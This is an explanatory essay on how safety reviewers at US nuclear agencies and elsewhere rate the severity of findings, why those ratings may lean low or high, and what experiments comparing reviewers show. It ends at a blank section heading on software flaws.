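# How Reviewers Rate the Safety Significance of Findings, and How Outsiders Audit the Ratings

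## How review findings are sorted by safety significance

In a safety review, people examine a plant, a design or a piece of software for ways it could cause harm or fails to meet its requirements. Each problem they record is called a finding. Findings range from an unsigned form to an emergency pump that would not have started, and no organisation has enough staff to give them all equal attention, so reviewers assign each one a severity class based on how much it matters for safety. Some schemes have two classes, while others have four or more. Inspectors of US nursing homes grade both the harm a problem does and how widely it occurs.

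A finding's class can determine whether the public hears of it, whether specialists analyse it, whether a regulator takes enforcement action, and whether work may start while the problem persists. Under-classification means giving a finding a lower class than the stated criteria and the available evidence support, and over-classification means giving it a higher one, which uses up money and attention that other problems may need more. A common complaint about safety reviews is that reviewers tend to under-classify. This is hard to test because a rating depends on several judgements, often made by different people, and any of them could introduce a bias. Two US nuclear agencies publish their procedures in enough detail to follow each judgement individually.

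### Two classes: before start-up or after

Contractors run most of the nuclear laboratories, reactors and weapons plants that the US Department of Energy (DOE) owns. A team carries out a readiness review before one of the more hazardous facilities first starts up, or restarts after a long shutdown or a major modification. A typical DOE review takes three weeks: one for documents, one for interviews and demonstrations on site, and one for writing the report.

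The DOE order that now governs these reviews, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), defines a finding fairly narrowly. The facility must have departed from a stated requirement, and the departure must be either a systematic failure to set up or run an adequate programme or control, or a failure that could have an unacceptable impact on the safety of staff, the facility, the public or the environment. An isolated slip with no such potential does not count. The previous DOE order, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), required a "significant failure" in the second case. The 2026 order drops the word "significant", which on its face widens the definition slightly.

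Reviewers then class each finding as pre-start, if it must be corrected for operations to begin safely, or post-start, if it needs correction because of longer-term concerns or the gradual deterioration of a programme. For example, a finding that operators cannot carry out the emergency shutdown procedure would be pre-start. A lapse in the site's system for scheduling refresher training could well be post-start, if the present operators are still competent. The contractor must resolve every pre-start finding before the facility runs, but post-start findings may stay open as long as an approved plan for correcting them is in place. Because there are only two classes, a reviewer who is unsure must still choose between delaying the facility and letting it start.

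The definitions alone will not settle a borderline case, so the DOE points reviewers to the screening criteria in its standard *Planning and Conducting Readiness Reviews* (2010). The standard is guidance, because the 2026 order makes no technical standard mandatory. An older checklist, the DOE's *Prestart and Post-Start Determination Criteria for Operational Readiness Reviews* (1996), illustrates how such screening works. It was an appendix to a handbook whose current edition is the DOE's *Team Leader's Good Practices for Readiness Reviews* (2015). It opens with ten yes-or-no questions, including whether the issue involves a safety system, whether it indicates a lack of adequate procedures, whether it has recurred often enough to suggest that earlier corrections did not work, and whether it involves a previously unknown risk to workers or the public.

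If the answer to any opening question is yes, the reviewer goes on to questions about impact. One is whether losing the item would prevent safe shutdown or cut off essential monitoring. DOE reviewers also had to consider whether operators would have less than ten minutes to act against an accident described in the facility's safety analysis, and whether the loss would put the facility outside that analysis. The opening questions exclude very few issues, since almost any problem at a nuclear site involves some procedure. Most of the sorting must therefore happen at the impact stage, where the answers require engineering judgement.

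The review team makes that judgement. Its leader approves the final report, every member must concur, and a member who disagrees can have a minority opinion included. The leader may not assess work for which he or she is directly responsible. In 2024 the DOE applied the same rule to every member of its own teams, but since August 2026 ordinary members need only avoid such assignments "to the maximum extent possible". For some restarts on DOE sites, such as one after more than 24 months of shutdown, the DOE leaves the review to the contractor, and a senior contractor official approves the restart. The contractor's reviewers still may not assess their own areas, but they work for the company that is waiting to restart, and they decide which findings can be left until after the restart.

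### Four colours: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's scale

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial power reactors in the United States. *Significance Determination Process* (2026), a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, sets out how inspectors rate problems as Green, White, Yellow or Red. These colours and a set of performance indicators determine how closely the agency oversees the plant afterwards.

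An inspector first asks whether there is a performance deficiency. The NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026) defines this as the plant owner's reasonably foreseeable and preventable failure to meet a regulatory requirement or a standard it had set for itself. If a pump breaks because of an inadequate maintenance procedure, the deficiency is the procedure, not the broken pump. Because the scale measures only the significance of poor performance, a dangerous condition that the owner could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented gets no colour, however much risk it adds. The NRC deals with such conditions by other means, such as new rules.

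Next the inspector decides whether the deficiency is minor or more-than-minor, using a test that the NRC rewrote in 2026. The owner must correct even minor violations, but inspectors do not routinely document those in their reports, so this decision largely determines whether outsiders learn of the problem. The agency uses the word "finding" only for more-than-minor deficiencies, although in the general sense a recorded minor deficiency is also a finding, with the lowest available rating.

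The NRC may also stop before answering either question. It can do so when the plant's licence or design documents are so ambiguous that staff cannot easily tell whether the owner broke a requirement, settling the matter would take considerable effort, and the issue would be no worse than Green even if it proved valid. Because the inquiry ends there, an error in that provisional judgement of low significance may go uncorrected.

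Where possible, the colour of a more-than-minor deficiency depends on a calculation of how much it raised the risk of an accident above the plant's normal level. Analysts use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the chances of equipment failures and human errors, to estimate the increase in two frequencies. The core damage frequency is the average number of accidents per year expected to damage the reactor's fuel. The large early release frequency covers only those that would also let a large amount of radioactive material escape early on.

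| Colour | Significance | Added core damage frequency, per year | Added large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 1 in 10 million |
| White | Low | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 10 million, up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 |
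| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 |

Each boundary is ten times the one before it, so an estimate has to be wrong by quite a lot to change the colour of a finding in the middle of a band, though a small error is enough near a boundary. Core damage frequency is of little use for rating lapses in security or emergency planning, and the NRC has separate criteria for these, some of them purely qualitative.

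### The review panel and the owner's reply

If the inspector screens a finding as Green, the only step normally left in the rating is the supervisors' check of the inspection report. Any other finding enters a much longer process, which the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2024) describes.

Managers usually first hold a review board to agree on what the deficiency is and how to evaluate it. For findings that need a risk calculation, one or more senior reactor analysts then prepare a detailed evaluation, and another qualified analyst gets at least five working days to review it. The peer reviewer checks whether the main assumptions are reasonable, how the analysts treated uncertainty, and whether the result is consistent with similar past cases.

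The case then goes to the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel. It has four voting members: a manager from the office responsible for the inspection, who sponsors the case, and representatives of the inspection programme, the relevant technical division and the Office of Enforcement. No rating above Green is official without the panel. Its members need consensus, which the NRC takes to mean that each member at least generally accepts the result. If they cannot agree, they write one-page statements of their positions and meet again, typically within two weeks. If they still disagree, the dispute goes to more senior managers. When the evidence is so limited that the choice of assumptions could move the colour across several boundaries, the panel can issue a preliminary rating of "greater than Green" without specifying the colour.

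The owner has ten days from the preliminary letter to tell the NRC how it will respond, and 40 days to respond, either in writing or at a regulatory conference, a meeting where its engineers can dispute the NRC's facts and assumptions. The public may watch most conferences but not take part. If the panel then lowers the finding to Green, the review ends. If the finding stays above Green, the owner may appeal, unless it declined the earlier chance to respond. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem. Enforcement depends on the colour. A violation behind a Green finding can be recorded as "non-cited", while one behind a White, Yellow or Red finding can bring a formal notice of violation.

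A mistaken Green rating gets much less scrutiny than a mistaken White one. A Green rating can rest on one inspector's reading of the screening questions and a supervisor's brief look at the report. A White rating must hold up to review by a board, an analyst, a peer reviewer, a panel and quite possibly the owner's engineers. The owner can argue that a preliminary rating is too high, but no outsider has a matching right to argue that it is too low. Staff who disagree with a screening result, for instance because they think a Green deserves further evaluation, must take the case to a board and then get approval from the director of the NRC's reactor oversight division. This doesn't prove that the final ratings are too low, since the later stages may be removing overestimates.

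### How the assumed duration sets the colour

A risk calculation looks like the part of the process with least room for opinion, but it depends heavily on its inputs. Take a plant whose normal core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year (1 × 10⁻⁵). With a certain backup pump out of action, the figure rises to 2 in 10,000 (2 × 10⁻⁴). The owner's poor maintenance disables the pump for some number of days. The added frequency, averaged over a year, is the difference between the two figures multiplied by the share of the year during which the pump was dead:

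added frequency = (2 × 10⁻⁴ − 1 × 10⁻⁵) × (days failed ÷ 365)

For a 30-day failure, this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is Yellow. A 10-day failure gives about 5 × 10⁻⁶ (White), and a one-day failure gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷ (Green). The pump, the plant and the maintenance error are the same in all three cases. With these figures, the colour changes from Green to White at just under two days, from White to Yellow at about 19 days, and from Yellow to Red at about 192 days.

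The NRC calls this duration the exposure time and includes any repair time during which the component could not do its job. Often nobody knows when the exposure time began. Suppose the pump passed a test 30 days ago and failed one today. If the analyst assumes that it broke straight after the earlier test, the exposure time is 30 days and the finding is Yellow. If the analyst assumes that it broke halfway between the tests, the exposure time is 15 days, the risk increase is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the finding is White. Both assumptions fit the test record and the arithmetic is correct in each case, so anyone checking the colour needs to see the assumed exposure time and the reasons for it.

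### Telling the errors apart

When a serious problem comes to light late, people tend to say that the reviewers "missed" it, whether they never recorded it (a missed finding) or recorded it but rated it too low (under-classification). The two errors need different remedies. More or better inspection helps against missed findings, but it does not correct the rating of a problem already on file.

Noise is unwanted scatter between ratings of the same finding, while bias is error that goes in one direction on average. Suppose 100 findings should all be rated White. One group of reviewers rates 70 of them White, 15 Green (too low) and 15 Yellow (too high). Another rates 70 White and 30 Green. Both groups have under-classified some findings, but only the second is biased, because its errors all go in the same direction. A few under-classified findings therefore don't establish bias unless the over-classified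 ones are counted too. Even that comparison can mislead at the ends of the scale, because reviewers who misrate a finding that should be Red can only rate it too low.

All of these comparisons need a reference rating, which is a rating treated as correct when scoring the others, such as an expert panel's verdict or a risk calculation. A rating can only be called too low relative to a reference. For missed findings, someone else must first discover the problem, and the reference rating then shows how serious the miss was, for example whether the reviewer overlooked a dead pump or a missing signature. Noise is a partial exception because disagreement between two reviewers shows that ratings vary, even if nobody knows who is right. But it doesn't show which reviewer erred, or whether their ratings are also too low on average. A reference rating can itself be wrong, as the pump example shows.

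The usual first measure of agreement between reviewers is the percentage of findings they put in the same class. When most findings fall into one class, this percentage can overstate how well the reviewers agree on the rest. Suppose two reviewers each rate the same 100 findings, and each rates 95 "low" and five "high". If they have no high finding in common, they still agree on 90 of the 100, even though they disagree on every finding that either of them rated high.

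Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement to expect from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers had rated findings at random, each calling 95% of them low, both would say "low" with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and both would say "high" with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Chance agreement is therefore 0.905, slightly more than the 0.90 they achieved, and kappa is −0.005 ÷ 0.095, or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the same reviewers had agreed on 98 findings, including four they both rated high, kappa would have been about 0.79. On longer scales such as the NRC's, analysts often use a weighted version, in which a disagreement between Green and Red counts more than one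 between Green and White.

Kappa measures only consistency, so two reviewers who both habitually rate findings one class too low can agree on every finding and score a perfect 1.

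## Why a reviewer might rate findings too low

Careful, honest reviewers could still share a habit of rating findings too low. They seldom know for certain whether a finding is significant, so a rating reflects both how likely they think it is to be significant and whether they would rather err by rating it too high or too low.

### The threshold for a high rating

Suppose a scheme has only two classes, high and low, and a reviewer judges that a finding has probability p of being significant. A low rating is then wrong with probability p, at a cost C_under. A high rating is wrong with probability 1 − p, at a cost C_over. On average the low rating costs p × C_under and the high rating costs (1 − p) × C_over, so the high rating is the cheaper choice whenever

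p > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the probability threshold above which a program that sorts cases into classes should choose a given class. The threshold can be far below one half, so the best decision can be to act as if the less likely answer were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

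If under-classifying a finding does society 20 times as much harm as over-classifying one, a finding warrants a high rating when its probability of being significant exceeds 1/21, or about 0.05. A reviewer who feels only a twofold difference uses a threshold of 1/3, or about 0.33, and gives a low rating to every finding in between. For example, among 100 findings that each have a 10% chance of being significant, about ten will be significant and 90 will not. If each false alarm does one unit of harm, rating all the findings low does society about 200 units of harm, while rating them all high does about 90. But the reviewer feels only two units for each significant finding rated low, and so compares 20 with 90 and rates them all low.

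A reviewer who used society's threshold would thus raise nine false alarms in this example for every correct high rating. So reviewers are not necessarily too cautious when false alarms greatly outnumber significant findings rated low. But this depends on the figure of 20, which people who regard over-classification as the larger problem are in effect disputing. If a false alarm shuts down a power station for a month, the true ratio may be much smaller.

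A reviewer's personal interests can distort the choice further. Suppose a high rating means a week of paperwork for the reviewer, whether or not it is right. Rating a significant finding low would damage the reviewer's reputation, which would be as bad as 50 weeks of paperwork, but only if the mistake were discovered, and only one in 100 is. The expected penalty is equivalent to half a week of paperwork, so a reviewer who cared about nothing else would rate every finding low, including those that were certainly significant. Elkan's formula does not apply to such cases, because it requires a mistake to be worse for the decision-maker than the correct decision. Most reviewers also care about safety, but the example shows that fear of discovery may do little to prevent low ratings when discovery is rare.

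Reviewers can often put off choosing a rating by investigating further. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a paper on when doctors should treat a suspected disease, uses two thresholds for the probability of disease because doctors can also order a test. They withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test in between. For a safety reviewer, the test might be a detailed risk calculation. The more time the calculation takes, the narrower the range of findings for which it seems worthwhile, and the more often reviewers rate findings on a first impression.

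### What a one-sided check does to the record

Even unbiased reviewers can rate too many findings low if most of the findings are significant. Suppose 900 of 1,000 findings are significant, and reviewers err 10% of the time in each direction. They wrongly rate 90 of the significant findings low and correctly rate 90 of the other 100 low. That makes 180 low ratings, when there should be 100.

A second reviewer who never makes a mistake now checks only the high ratings and lowers the 90 that are wrong. This leaves 90 high and 910 low ratings, and the ten remaining errors are all under-classified findings. Anyone who studied only the second reviewer's corrections would see 90 ratings lowered and none raised, and might conclude that under-classification never happened. Someone who re-rated 100 of the 910 low ratings at random would expect to find about one of these errors, and would have roughly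 a one in three chance of finding none.

The NRC's review panel is one-sided in roughly this way because it does not normally see findings screened as Green. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a similar filter at NASA before it lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Safety staff heard about a problem only if engineers had already defined it as serious.

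### Pressures towards a low rating

A high rating usually creates work for the reviewer or for colleagues. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. Engineers rank a hazard by its severity, by how often drivers are exposed to it and by how hard it is to control, and then add up the ranks. A total of 10 puts the hazard in class D, the strictest, and a total of 9 puts it in class C. Krisper estimates that moving a borderline hazard from D to C halves the development effort. Lowering its exposure by one rank is enough to move it. The top exposure rank covers situations that arise on almost every drive, and the next covers those that arise at least once a month, so the team must decide where to put something that happens on three drives in four. Krisper shows that the standard leaves room for teams to choose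 the rating that requires less work, but does not show that they do.

Reviewers may also depend on the people whose work they judge, as DOE contractors' staff do when they review their own employer's restart. According to Vaughan, NASA's safety offices were funded by the activities they oversaw. NASA also cut safety staff, and its internal safety organisation could not run its own tests to challenge an engineer's assessment. Dependence can therefore lower ratings even if nobody fears the boss, because reviewers who cannot test a claim have little choice but to accept it.

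A formally independent reviewer may still want to avoid complaints. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models a regulator who must be tough or generous towards a firm without being sure which is right. The firm knows which is right, and it publicises the regulator's mistake only when a tough decision was wrong. Future employers and professional peers judge the regulator's ability from what they hear. Able regulators mostly get tough decisions right, so they have little to fear. Less able ones sometimes choose generosity regardless of the evidence, because nobody will expose a generous mistake. If they always did, peers would take any tough decision as proof of ability, and even a weak regulator would gain by making one. Regulators therefore make too many generous decisions overall, and the excess grows as they care more about their reputation. In safety reviews, the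 firm's counterpart is a plant owner who contests high ratings and keeps quiet about low ones.

Leaver tested the model on US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, the tough decision is to open a review that may cut its prices. If firms were winning commissioners over with favours, longer terms of office should give them more opportunity to do so and lead to fewer reviews. If commissioners were avoiding criticism, longer terms should make them worry less about their next job and lead to more reviews. Leaver found that moving from five-year to six-year terms was associated with a rise of about six percentage points in the yearly chance of a review, and about 12 points where operating costs were lowest. This is evidence against favours as the explanation in that setting, but price reviews differ from safety ratings, and term length is only an indirect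 measure of concern for reputation.

The burden of proof also matters. If a finding stays low until somebody proves it serious, missing data favours the low rating. Requiring 90% confidence before giving a high rating would make sense only if rating a finding too high were nine times as bad as rating it too low. Engineers warned about the cold weather before Challenger's last flight, but Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they lacked the data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. If the managers had required proof that flying was safe, the same lack of data would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

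Reviewers may also anchor on the first rating, staying too close to it when new evidence arrives. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) looked for this in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, a randomised trial with 108 researchers. One group scored a paper and later revised its scores. Without anchoring, the revised scores should have matched those of a control group, and Liu and colleagues found no significant difference. Because participants were revising their own scores for research papers, the trial doesn't show whether a reviewer would defer to a colleague's rating of a faulty valve. Anchoring would also make later ratings too low only if the first rating was too low.

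Vaughan's best-known explanation is the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept faults that depart from the design. On the shuttle these included erosion of the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, and foam breaking off the fuel tank. A flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, which suggested that a fix had worked. Engineers thought some incidents were unlikely to recur because they were so unusual, and came to see others as normal because they happened so often. Each decision that a fault was safe to fly with went up through NASA's four levels of flight review and became part of the basis for the next.

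Safe flights are evidence of safety, so lowering a rating after many of them is not always a mistake, but they may be weaker evidence than they seem. Challenger was lost after 24 successful shuttle launches, and a run that long would happen about 38% of the time even if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of losing the shuttle. Vaughan notes that NASA did halt flights for problems it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. The tendency she describes affected ambiguous faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Because she worked backwards from two accidents, her account cannot show how often engineers were right to become used to a recurring fault.

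### Risk matrices and unequal risks

Some errors come from the scale itself. Many organisations rate findings with a risk matrix, a table that combines a frequency class and a severity class into one rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It can also give very different risks the same rating, which he called range compression, or even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

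One of Cox's examples, which Krisper retells, compares two fuel leaks under a US military standard. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency class. The first leak is rated a medium risk because an ounce counts as negligible severity, and the second is rated high because ten pounds counts as marginal or critical. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

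Such reversals are most likely when severe hazards are rare and mild ones common. Suppose a matrix scores frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each at 0.5. It rates a hazard low if both scores are below 0.5 and medium if only one is above. A hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.1 gets a medium rating, though its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 gets a low rating, though its risk is 0.14. If frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, as they do here, every medium hazard carries less risk than every low one, so ranking these hazards at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

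Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the criticism on 12 infection risks from blood transfusions in Canada. Severe infections were indeed rarer, and the calculated risks of those rated low differed by a factor of 1,000. But in the real data, every risk rated medium was larger than every risk rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after adding hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the data. They advised users to be sceptical of matrices but not to abandon them.

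Range compression means that a finding near the top of the low class gets the same treatment as a nearly harmless one, though compression does not by itself favour low ratings. If the reviewer applied the matrix correctly, the finding has the class that the criteria call for, so it is not under-classified. The fault is then in the criteria, and retraining reviewers would not correct it.

### Pressures towards a high rating

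The same reasoning about the consequences of errors can also push ratings up. A reviewer who passes a fault that later kills someone may face an inquiry, while one who demands an unnecessary repair may face only a complaint from the plant manager. Radiologists appear to feel similar pressure. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) fitted a model to data on how radiologists diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the model, radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false diagnosis, and less skilled radiologists therefore diagnose pneumonia on weaker evidence. They are less sure that any given patient is healthy, so diagnosing pneumonia in more patients is a reasonable precaution.

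Leaver's weaker regulators are too generous and these weaker radiologists are too ready to find disease, but both groups are avoiding the mistake that would hurt them more. Low skill can therefore bias judgments in either direction. A reviewer who fears criticism could rate findings too low if the critics are mostly plant owners, or too high if they are mostly accident investigators.

Credit for findings can also push ratings up. An inspector whose managers count serious findings has a reason to rate a doubtful one as serious, and so does a consultant who hopes to sell the follow-up work. Trials of auditor pay are relevant to the general point that rewards change what people report.

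Vague criteria can push ratings up or down. If a scheme gave a high rating for a "yes" to any of the broad opening questions in the DOE's old checklist, a cautious reviewer could justify one for nearly anything. A reviewer who wanted a low rating could just as easily use a phrase like "unacceptable impact" to justify it. Vague wording therefore strengthens whatever pressure reviewers already feel, and it makes ratings less consistent if different reviewers feel different pressures.

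### Telling the mechanisms apart

Asking reviewers for a probability as well as a class would help show why they rate findings too low. Suppose a reviewer gives a finding a 20% chance of being significant and rates it low, although the criteria call for a high rating at that probability. If later evidence shows that such estimates are accurate, the reviewer's threshold for a high rating must be too high, which points to workload, dependence, criticism or the burden of proof. If the estimates themselves are too low, anchoring or habituation is more likely. However, reviewers may adjust the probability they state to fit the rating they want to give.

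| Proposed cause | Direction | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Second review of high ratings only | Down | The lean appears in final ratings but not in first ones |
| Extra work | Down | Ratings rise when another team takes over the follow-up work |
| Dependence on the reviewed party | Down | The same reviewers rate higher when the finding comes from an organisation that has no hold over them |
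| One-sided criticism | Down | The lean is strongest among less able reviewers and shrinks when mistakes in both directions become public |
| Burden of proof | Down | Errors cluster where data are thin, and ratings rise when the owner must prove safety |
| Anchoring | Either | Reviewers shown a randomly chosen first rating move towards it, whether it is high or low |
| Normalisation of deviance | Down | Newcomers rate a recurring fault higher than veterans do from the same file |
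| Coarse risk matrix | Either | Reviewers agree and apply the matrix correctly, but a risk calculation ranks the findings differently |
| Blame for missed hazards | Up | Ratings rise after a publicised accident elsewhere, even for unrelated faults |
| Credit for findings | Up | Ratings rise when managers start counting serious findings and fall when they stop |
| Vague criteria | Either | Clearer wording reduces the scatter between reviewers |

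Poor skill and a badly placed threshold can both lead a reviewer to rate significant findings too low, so they are easy to confuse. The radiology study offers a way to separate them, using 4.67 million X-rays from US veterans' emergency rooms, where radiologists received cases at random, according to Stanford FSI's *Missed diagnoses*. The researchers counted a case as missed if the patient came back within ten days and tested positive. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often should have missed fewer cases. But Chan reported in a talk, *Selection with Skills*, that the patients they cleared were more likely to have pneumonia, so the radiologists must have differed in skill too. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses. The same test is harder to run on safety reviewers, because managers often assign findings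 by speciality and a wrongly rated fault may go for years without causing an accident.

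## Experiments in which several reviewers rate the same finding

Safety reviewers usually rate different findings in their ordinary work, so a difference between their ratings may be justified. Researchers can rule out differences between findings as the cause by having several reviewers each rate the same finding alone.

### NRC officials and the four colours

Barhorst-Cates, Hanna and Ciavarelli (2026), in *An Evaluation of Decision Variability in Two Nuclear Power Regulatory Processes*, asked 13 NRC officials, mostly directors and deputy directors, to rate the same five findings as Green, White, Yellow or Red. The officials had worked with the colour process for 14.5 years on average.

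The scenarios were based on real cases but used invented plant names, so that nobody could rely on what they knew about a particular plant. Each followed the format of the packets that NRC officials read before a review panel, with the calculated risk, the exposure time, the owner's position and the main uncertainties. The evidence clearly pointed to one level of risk in some scenarios but was less clear in others, for instance because a fault might also affect equipment that the risk calculation left out.

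| Scenario | Added core damage frequency, per year | Officials' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, clear | Below 1 in 10 million | 58% Green, 42% White |
| Low risk, unclear | Below 1 in 10 million | 50% Green, 50% White |
| Medium risk, unclear | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 59% Green, 33% White, 8% Yellow |
| High risk, clear | Above 1 in 10,000 | Some Red |
| High risk, unclear | Above 1 in 10,000 | No Red |

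The low-risk results are the most surprising. Nearly half of the officials chose White, even though they had been shown a calculated risk less than a tenth of what a White rating normally requires. They may have done so because every packet also explained why the finding had not screened as Green at an earlier stage, which could suggest that it mattered.

An expert judged which colours were acceptable for each scenario. About 64% of the ratings were acceptable, 21% were too high and 15.5% were too low, which would match 37, 12 and nine ratings out of 58. The White ratings of the two low-risk scenarios and the single Yellow rating of the medium-risk one would account for all 12 high ratings, so the nine low ones would all come from the high-risk scenarios. Barhorst-Cates and colleagues likewise describe a risk of wasted resources in the low-risk cases and of too little regulatory action in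 the high-risk ones.

So the officials did not generally rate findings too low. But the pattern doesn't show that they were unbiased, because errors at the ends of the scale can only go one way. Bias would be easiest to detect in the middle of the scale, where the study had only one scenario. That scenario was on the boundary between Green and White, where either colour is defensible.

The balance of errors also depends on the mix of scenarios. On the counts above, officials rated about 46% of the low-risk cases too high and about 41% of the high-risk cases too low. At the same rates, they would rate about 37 findings too high and eight too low in a set of 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk findings. With 20 low-risk and 80 high-risk findings, they would rate about nine too high and 33 too low. The 12 to nine split is therefore weak evidence of which error is more common in the NRC's real work.

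### How far to trust the expert's verdict

The balance also depends on a single expert, who seems to have been lenient about the high-risk scenarios. Both should be Red by the NRC's numerical thresholds, but none of the about 11 officials who rated the unclear one chose Red. If the expert had insisted on Red, that scenario alone would have produced more than nine low ratings, so the expert evidently accepted a lower colour from at least some of the officials.

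That may have been right, since NRC officials are supposed to weigh other evidence alongside the calculated figure. But under a strict reading of the thresholds, the low ratings could well outnumber the high ones. Anyone who cites this study as evidence that ratings lean high or low is relying heavily on the expert's view of two scenarios.

Barhorst-Cates and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios may have misled people. If a packet made a low-risk fault look worse than intended, the officials who chose White were responding sensibly to what they read. Several officials also said that in a real case they would have asked the owner questions or requested more risk analysis. A panel of NRC experts had reviewed the scenarios, which makes serious errors less likely, but people who already know the intended answer are not ideal judges of how others will read a scenario.

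The officials' confidence would have been little help in finding the errors, because those who gave acceptable ratings were only about 8% more confident than those who did not. More experienced officials seemed less confident, but Barhorst-Cates and colleagues did not test this statistically because there were so few people.

Perhaps the largest difference from real cases is that each official worked alone, whereas a real review panel decides together after many other people have contributed. If the NRC drew panels of four at random from the 12 officials whose ratings of the clear low-risk scenario fit the published percentages, about 92% would start with at least one member favouring Green and one favouring White. Most panels would therefore have errors to correct, but the experiment cannot show whether discussion would bring them closer to the right answer or just closer to their most senior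 member's view. Barhorst-Cates and colleagues recommend that panel members form their own ratings before they meet. The NRC could investigate the effect of discussion by keeping those ratings and comparing them with the final colours.

### Choosing an inspection team

Ten officials with similar experience, all of whom also took part in the colour test, did a second exercise. After an incident at a plant, the NRC decides whether ordinary inspection is enough or to send a special inspection team, a larger augmented team or, for the most serious events, an incident investigation team. The officials made this choice for five other scenarios, and the expert accepted 95.6% of their answers. In the only two errors, officials chose a special team for the clear high-risk scenario, where the expert expected an augmented one.

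The choices of inspection look far more consistent than the colour ratings, but this is partly because the expert accepted two answers for the medium-risk scenario. In that scenario, 56% of officials chose ordinary inspection and 44% chose a special team, and both counted as correct. If nine officials answered, as the percentages suggest, two picked at random would agree about 44% of the time, which is close to the 41% for the medium-risk scenario in the colour test.

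The contrast is clearest in the low-risk scenarios, where the officials were unanimous about the inspection team but two chosen at random would agree on the colour less than half the time. Barhorst-Cates and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that the colour scale demands more precision because its bands are narrower. That could well matter near a boundary, but it doesn't easily explain disagreement over findings at less than a tenth of the White threshold.

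The officials' written reasons suggest that some disagreement came from different thresholds for sending the larger team rather than different readings of the facts. Some officials preferred to send the smaller team first and a larger one if it found something serious, while others preferred to start with the larger team as a precaution.

Barhorst-Cates and colleagues conclude that the NRC's oversight programme as a whole supports reliable and objective decisions. The inspection choices fit that conclusion reasonably well, but the colour ratings do not. The NRC paid for the study, and Hanna, a former NRC employee, proposed it.

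### Auditors at Koeberg

*An Exploratory Analysis of Quality Management Audit Findings* (Simons, 2016) examines auditors who rate findings as high, medium or low using written criteria, without the numerical thresholds that the NRC's officials had. The auditors worked at Koeberg, South Africa's only nuclear power station, where managers had begun to question why audits reached such different conclusions. *Exploring variability among quality management system auditors* (Simons, Bester and Moll, 2017) is a journal article on the same subject.

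Simons used the Delphi technique, in which a panel of experts answers questions in rounds and each round builds on the previous answers. The auditors first described in their own words what was wrong with the rating process, then said how far they agreed with statements based on those answers. Simons also ran several surveys, including one in which eleven auditors rated the same set of past findings and did not all agree on the rating of any finding.

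Simons treated the original audit team's ratings as correct, but the team may have been wrong where the eleven auditors disagreed with it. Of the 18 findings on which the auditors best matched the team's ratings, 14 were medium, two were high and presumably the other two were low. This could mean that auditors tend to choose the middle of the scale, as the NRC officials seemed to, or that most of the findings were medium to begin with.

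The test probably exaggerated the disagreement, because the auditors saw only a short description of each finding, without the original team's justification. In another of the surveys, every auditor reported considering a finding's consequences when rating it, while 40% also considered its effects and 50% its cause. The descriptions often left out the consequences, so the auditors had to imagine them.

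Even so, the auditors thought the criteria were a problem. In the first round, three of five called them poorly defined, and two said the criteria were not designed for a nuclear plant. In the second round, five of six agreed that a set method for rating would make them more consistent. Three agreed that the auditors' skills were to blame, two were neutral and one disagreed.

Simons noticed that the auditors said ratings should reflect safety and reliability as well as quality, but mostly picked quality risks when they ranked the risks in sample findings. One participant suggested that this was to be expected of a group of quality professionals. If so, they may share a blind spot that comparing their ratings with each other would not reveal.

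Simons attributes the inconsistency mainly to the lack of a method for identifying and ranking risks and to too much reliance on each auditor's experience. The proposed remedies include making auditors aware of what influences their ratings and making better use of the mix of people in an audit team. These ideas are plausible, but Simons did not test whether they made ratings more consistent.

### Scoring software flaws, twice

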